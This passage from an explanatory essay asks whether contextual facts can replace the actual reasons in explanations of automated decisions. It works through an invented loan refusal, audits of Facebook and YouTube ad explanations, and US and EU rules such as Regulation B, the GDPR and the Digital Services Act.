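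## Can context replace the actual reasons when a person asks why?

A moderator can use context because she has a case to decide. The person affected by the decision wants to know whether it rested on a mistake they can contest, or what they could change to get a better result next time. They can't learn the actual reasons from context, though it can help them act on those reasons once they know them.

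### A refused loan

In an invented example, Nadia applies for a loan. The lender's model starts at 100 points. It subtracts one point for each per cent of her income that goes on existing debts, and 10 points for each late payment on her credit record. Her debts take 45 per cent of her income and her record shows one late payment, so her score is

100 − 45 − 10 = 45

The lender automatically refuses anyone who scores below 60. Its letter to Nadia reads, "You have lived at your address for four months. Most applicants we approve have lived at theirs for more than two years." Both sentences are true, but the model doesn't use time at an address. The second is true because people who stay in one place for years also tend to have smaller debts.

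Nadia decides to stay where she is for two years and then apply again. She turns down a cheaper flat, although the lower rent would have let her pay off some of her debts.

| What changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | Refused |
| She stays at her address for two more years | 45 | Refused |
| She gets the late payment removed from her record | 55 | Refused |
| She cuts her debt payments to 30% of her income | 60 | Approved |
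| She gets the late payment removed and cuts her debt payments to 40% | 60 | Approved |

The letter also deprives her of a chance to contest the decision. If a company recorded the late payment by mistake, she could ask for a correction, but she has no reason to think the late payment mattered.

The same letter from another lender might give the real reason. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the legislative history of a 1976 change to US credit law. That history gives short residence in an area as an example of a reason that refused applicants would benefit from knowing. Nadia can't tell from the wording whether her lender has given the real reason.

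### What Facebook told people about its advertisements

Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button gave users reasons for the ads they saw. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues checked these explanations by buying ads themselves, so they knew the true targeting criteria.

Researchers recruited 35 people, whose browsers recorded each advertisement and its explanation. They then ran 135 campaigns suggesting holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and 96 of these reached at least one of the 35. Most explanations on Facebook had two parts. The first gave "one reason" for the advertisement, which was something the advertiser had chosen. The second began "There may be other reasons" and mentioned age, gender and location.

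The first part of the explanation left a lot out. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes at once, but Facebook never showed more than one. When the attributes were of the same type, it showed the most common one. For example, if an advertiser targeted people interested in both video games and photography, the explanation mentioned only video games, which had 915 million interested users against 659 million for photography.

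Both interests were causes, since someone who lacked either would not have been in the audience. But an advertiser who wanted to hide a sensitive criterion could have added a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, and Facebook might have shown that instead.

The second part sometimes contained things the advertiser had not chosen. In 65 campaigns, the researchers set no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in the place where the user was. Andreou and colleagues call an explanation incorrect if it states that the advertiser used an attribute it had not used, and misleading if it only presents that attribute as a possibility. The explanations with locations were therefore misleading, though the researchers did not think Facebook had intended this.

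The audit is direct evidence that a major platform presented facts as possible reasons when the advertiser had not used them. It covered only the advertiser's choices, so it can't rule out that location affected how Facebook matched advertisements to users. The researchers also did not ask users what they concluded from the explanations, so the audit is only indirect evidence about whether people mistake context for the cause.

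### What platforms show now

Those results come from an earlier version of the tool, which Meta, Facebook's owner, redesigned in 2023. By April 2025, Meta had extended the tool across Instagram's feed, stories and reels. According to *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), the redesigned tool groups people's activity on and off Meta's services into topics and tells them how this activity "may inform" the models that choose advertisements.

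In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that people in Germany received up to March 2025. They found that Facebook and Instagram now separate "Advertiser choices" from what Meta inferred about the user, which makes it clearer who chose a criterion. But Meta has also removed some specific details, such as employer and education. And a topic that "may" have informed a model did not necessarily do so.

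Benzaamia and colleagues also tested YouTube by searching for phrases such as "Rent a car" from four new profiles with different privacy settings. Eleven advertisements reached all four profiles. YouTube gave search terms as a reason only to the profile with both personalisation and search history switched on. It gave the other three only the time of day and their general location as reasons. If the searches triggered the advertisements for every profile, as the researchers believe, three of the four explanations left out the cause and gave facts that could apply to almost anyone.

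### US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored.

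Nadia's letter would break this rule. Adding her debts and the late payment wouldn't fix it if the lender still listed her time at the address as a reason.

The commentary suggests ways to choose the main reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose they lose an average of 35 points for debts and 5 for late payments. Nadia lost 45 and 10, so she fell 10 points behind them on debts and 5 on late payments. Her debts are therefore the first reason and the late payment is the second. Her time at the address can't be listed as a reason because it didn't change her score.

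The answer changes if a person made the decision. Suppose Nadia had passed with a score of 62, and a loan officer had then refused her because she had moved recently. Her time at the address would be context for the model's score, but it would be the actual reason for the refusal, so the lender would have to state it.

Lenders often use sample forms that list common reasons. The instructions for these forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, warn that a lender doesn't meet its duty by ticking a reason it did not use.

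Regulation B leaves some room for context outside the reasons. For example, a lender could tell Nadia how to dispute an error in her credit record. The commentary doesn't cover whether the sentence about her address could appear elsewhere in the letter, under a heading that says the model did not use it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B's separate requirement to give the reasons for the refusal.

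The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how these duties apply to AI, but the duties remain. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions by complex algorithms, and a later circular dealt with the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents the CFPB withdrew. The commentary still contained the wording about factors "actually considered or scored" in August 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

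### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what that phrase means.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit standing too poor. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

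The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", and that the explanation must let her understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used. If the Austrian court confirmed the mismatch, the company would have to explain how it had reached the real result. Context alone can't meet this standard because it plays no part in the procedure.

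A formula wouldn't meet it either, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have altered the result. Nadia could be told, "If your debt payments had been 30 per cent of your income, you would have scored 60." This tells the person affected the result of an intervention.

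The judgment doesn't forbid adding context, but adding a lot could make the explanation less concise. The right also applies only to significant decisions that a system makes without human involvement. A credit score from an outside company can count as such a decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*.

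Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers certain decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk AI system. It provides for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Context alone would leave out the system's role. But a fact that the model never used could be a main element of the decision if a loan officer relied on it. The article doesn't specify how much a lender must reveal about the model's inputs.

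The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see each advertisement. Benzaamia and colleagues take this to mean that a platform should neither leave out reasons that contributed materially nor present attributes that had no influence. On that reading, YouTube's mention of the time of day and Facebook's old guesses about location could not replace the real parameters. The provision requires the information to be clear, concise and unambiguous, but doesn't say whether a platform may show other facts about the user alongside the main parameters.

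In 2020, the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute published broader guidance that sorts explanations into six types: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The rationale type gives the reasons for a decision, and the data type covers what data went into it. Context fits more easily into the other four types, such as who is responsible or how the decision may affect the person. An organisation that gave only those four would not have explained why it made the decision.

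### Who can check the explanation

The moderator may be able to rerun her classifier with a different input, but an applicant usually can't rerun a lender's model. In CK's case, an expert for the Austrian court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

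The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require the company to give all of this to CK. If the information includes other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Officials may therefore have to check whether an explanation is faithful.

### Trade secrets, gaming and readability

Dun & Bradstreet claimed that it didn't have to tell CK anything more because of a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases. The Court ruled that a country can't deny access as a general rule, because someone has to weigh the company's interests against the person's in each case.

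Even a short explanation can reveal part of a model. If the lender tells Nadia that she would pass with debt payments at 30 per cent, or at 40 per cent without the late payment, she can work out that a late payment lowers the limit on debt payments by 10 percentage points. Enough letters like this would reveal all of a simple model. The lender therefore has a reason to limit the detail in each letter, but not to replace the actual reasons with information about her address.

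People may also use the reasons to game the system. Nadia could move a debt into her brother's name, which would raise her score without making her more likely to repay. But she might instead pay the debt off, which is good for her and the lender. She is more likely to do so if she knows that the debt lowers her score. The lender can reduce cheating by checking for hidden debts.

Gaming the system is a bigger problem in moderation. If the woman who wrote the river-district post learns that "vermin" triggered the flag, she can misspell it next time. The network might reasonably withhold the word, but it should tell her that it is doing so and which rule the post broke. If it mentions only her three past removals, she may use her appeal to dispute those.

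Readability is the hardest problem in explaining large models. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on explanations for Meta's advertising system, describe models that make unintuitive connections between people's activity and advertisements. Their system had one or two seconds to produce an explanation while someone looked at an advertisement. A short explanation can still include something that drove the result, though a designer working within that time limit might prefer a simple fact that sounds relevant.

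The CFPB's commentary allows lenders to be brief. It does not require a specific number of reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. Such brevity makes the notice easier to read, but the applicant may have to guess what to change.

An accurate reason can also be puzzling. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was an actual reason, even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. A more familiar reason would be easier to accept, but it would be false. The lender could keep "age of automobile" as the stated reason and add a sentence of context about how the age of a car relates to repayment among its past customers.
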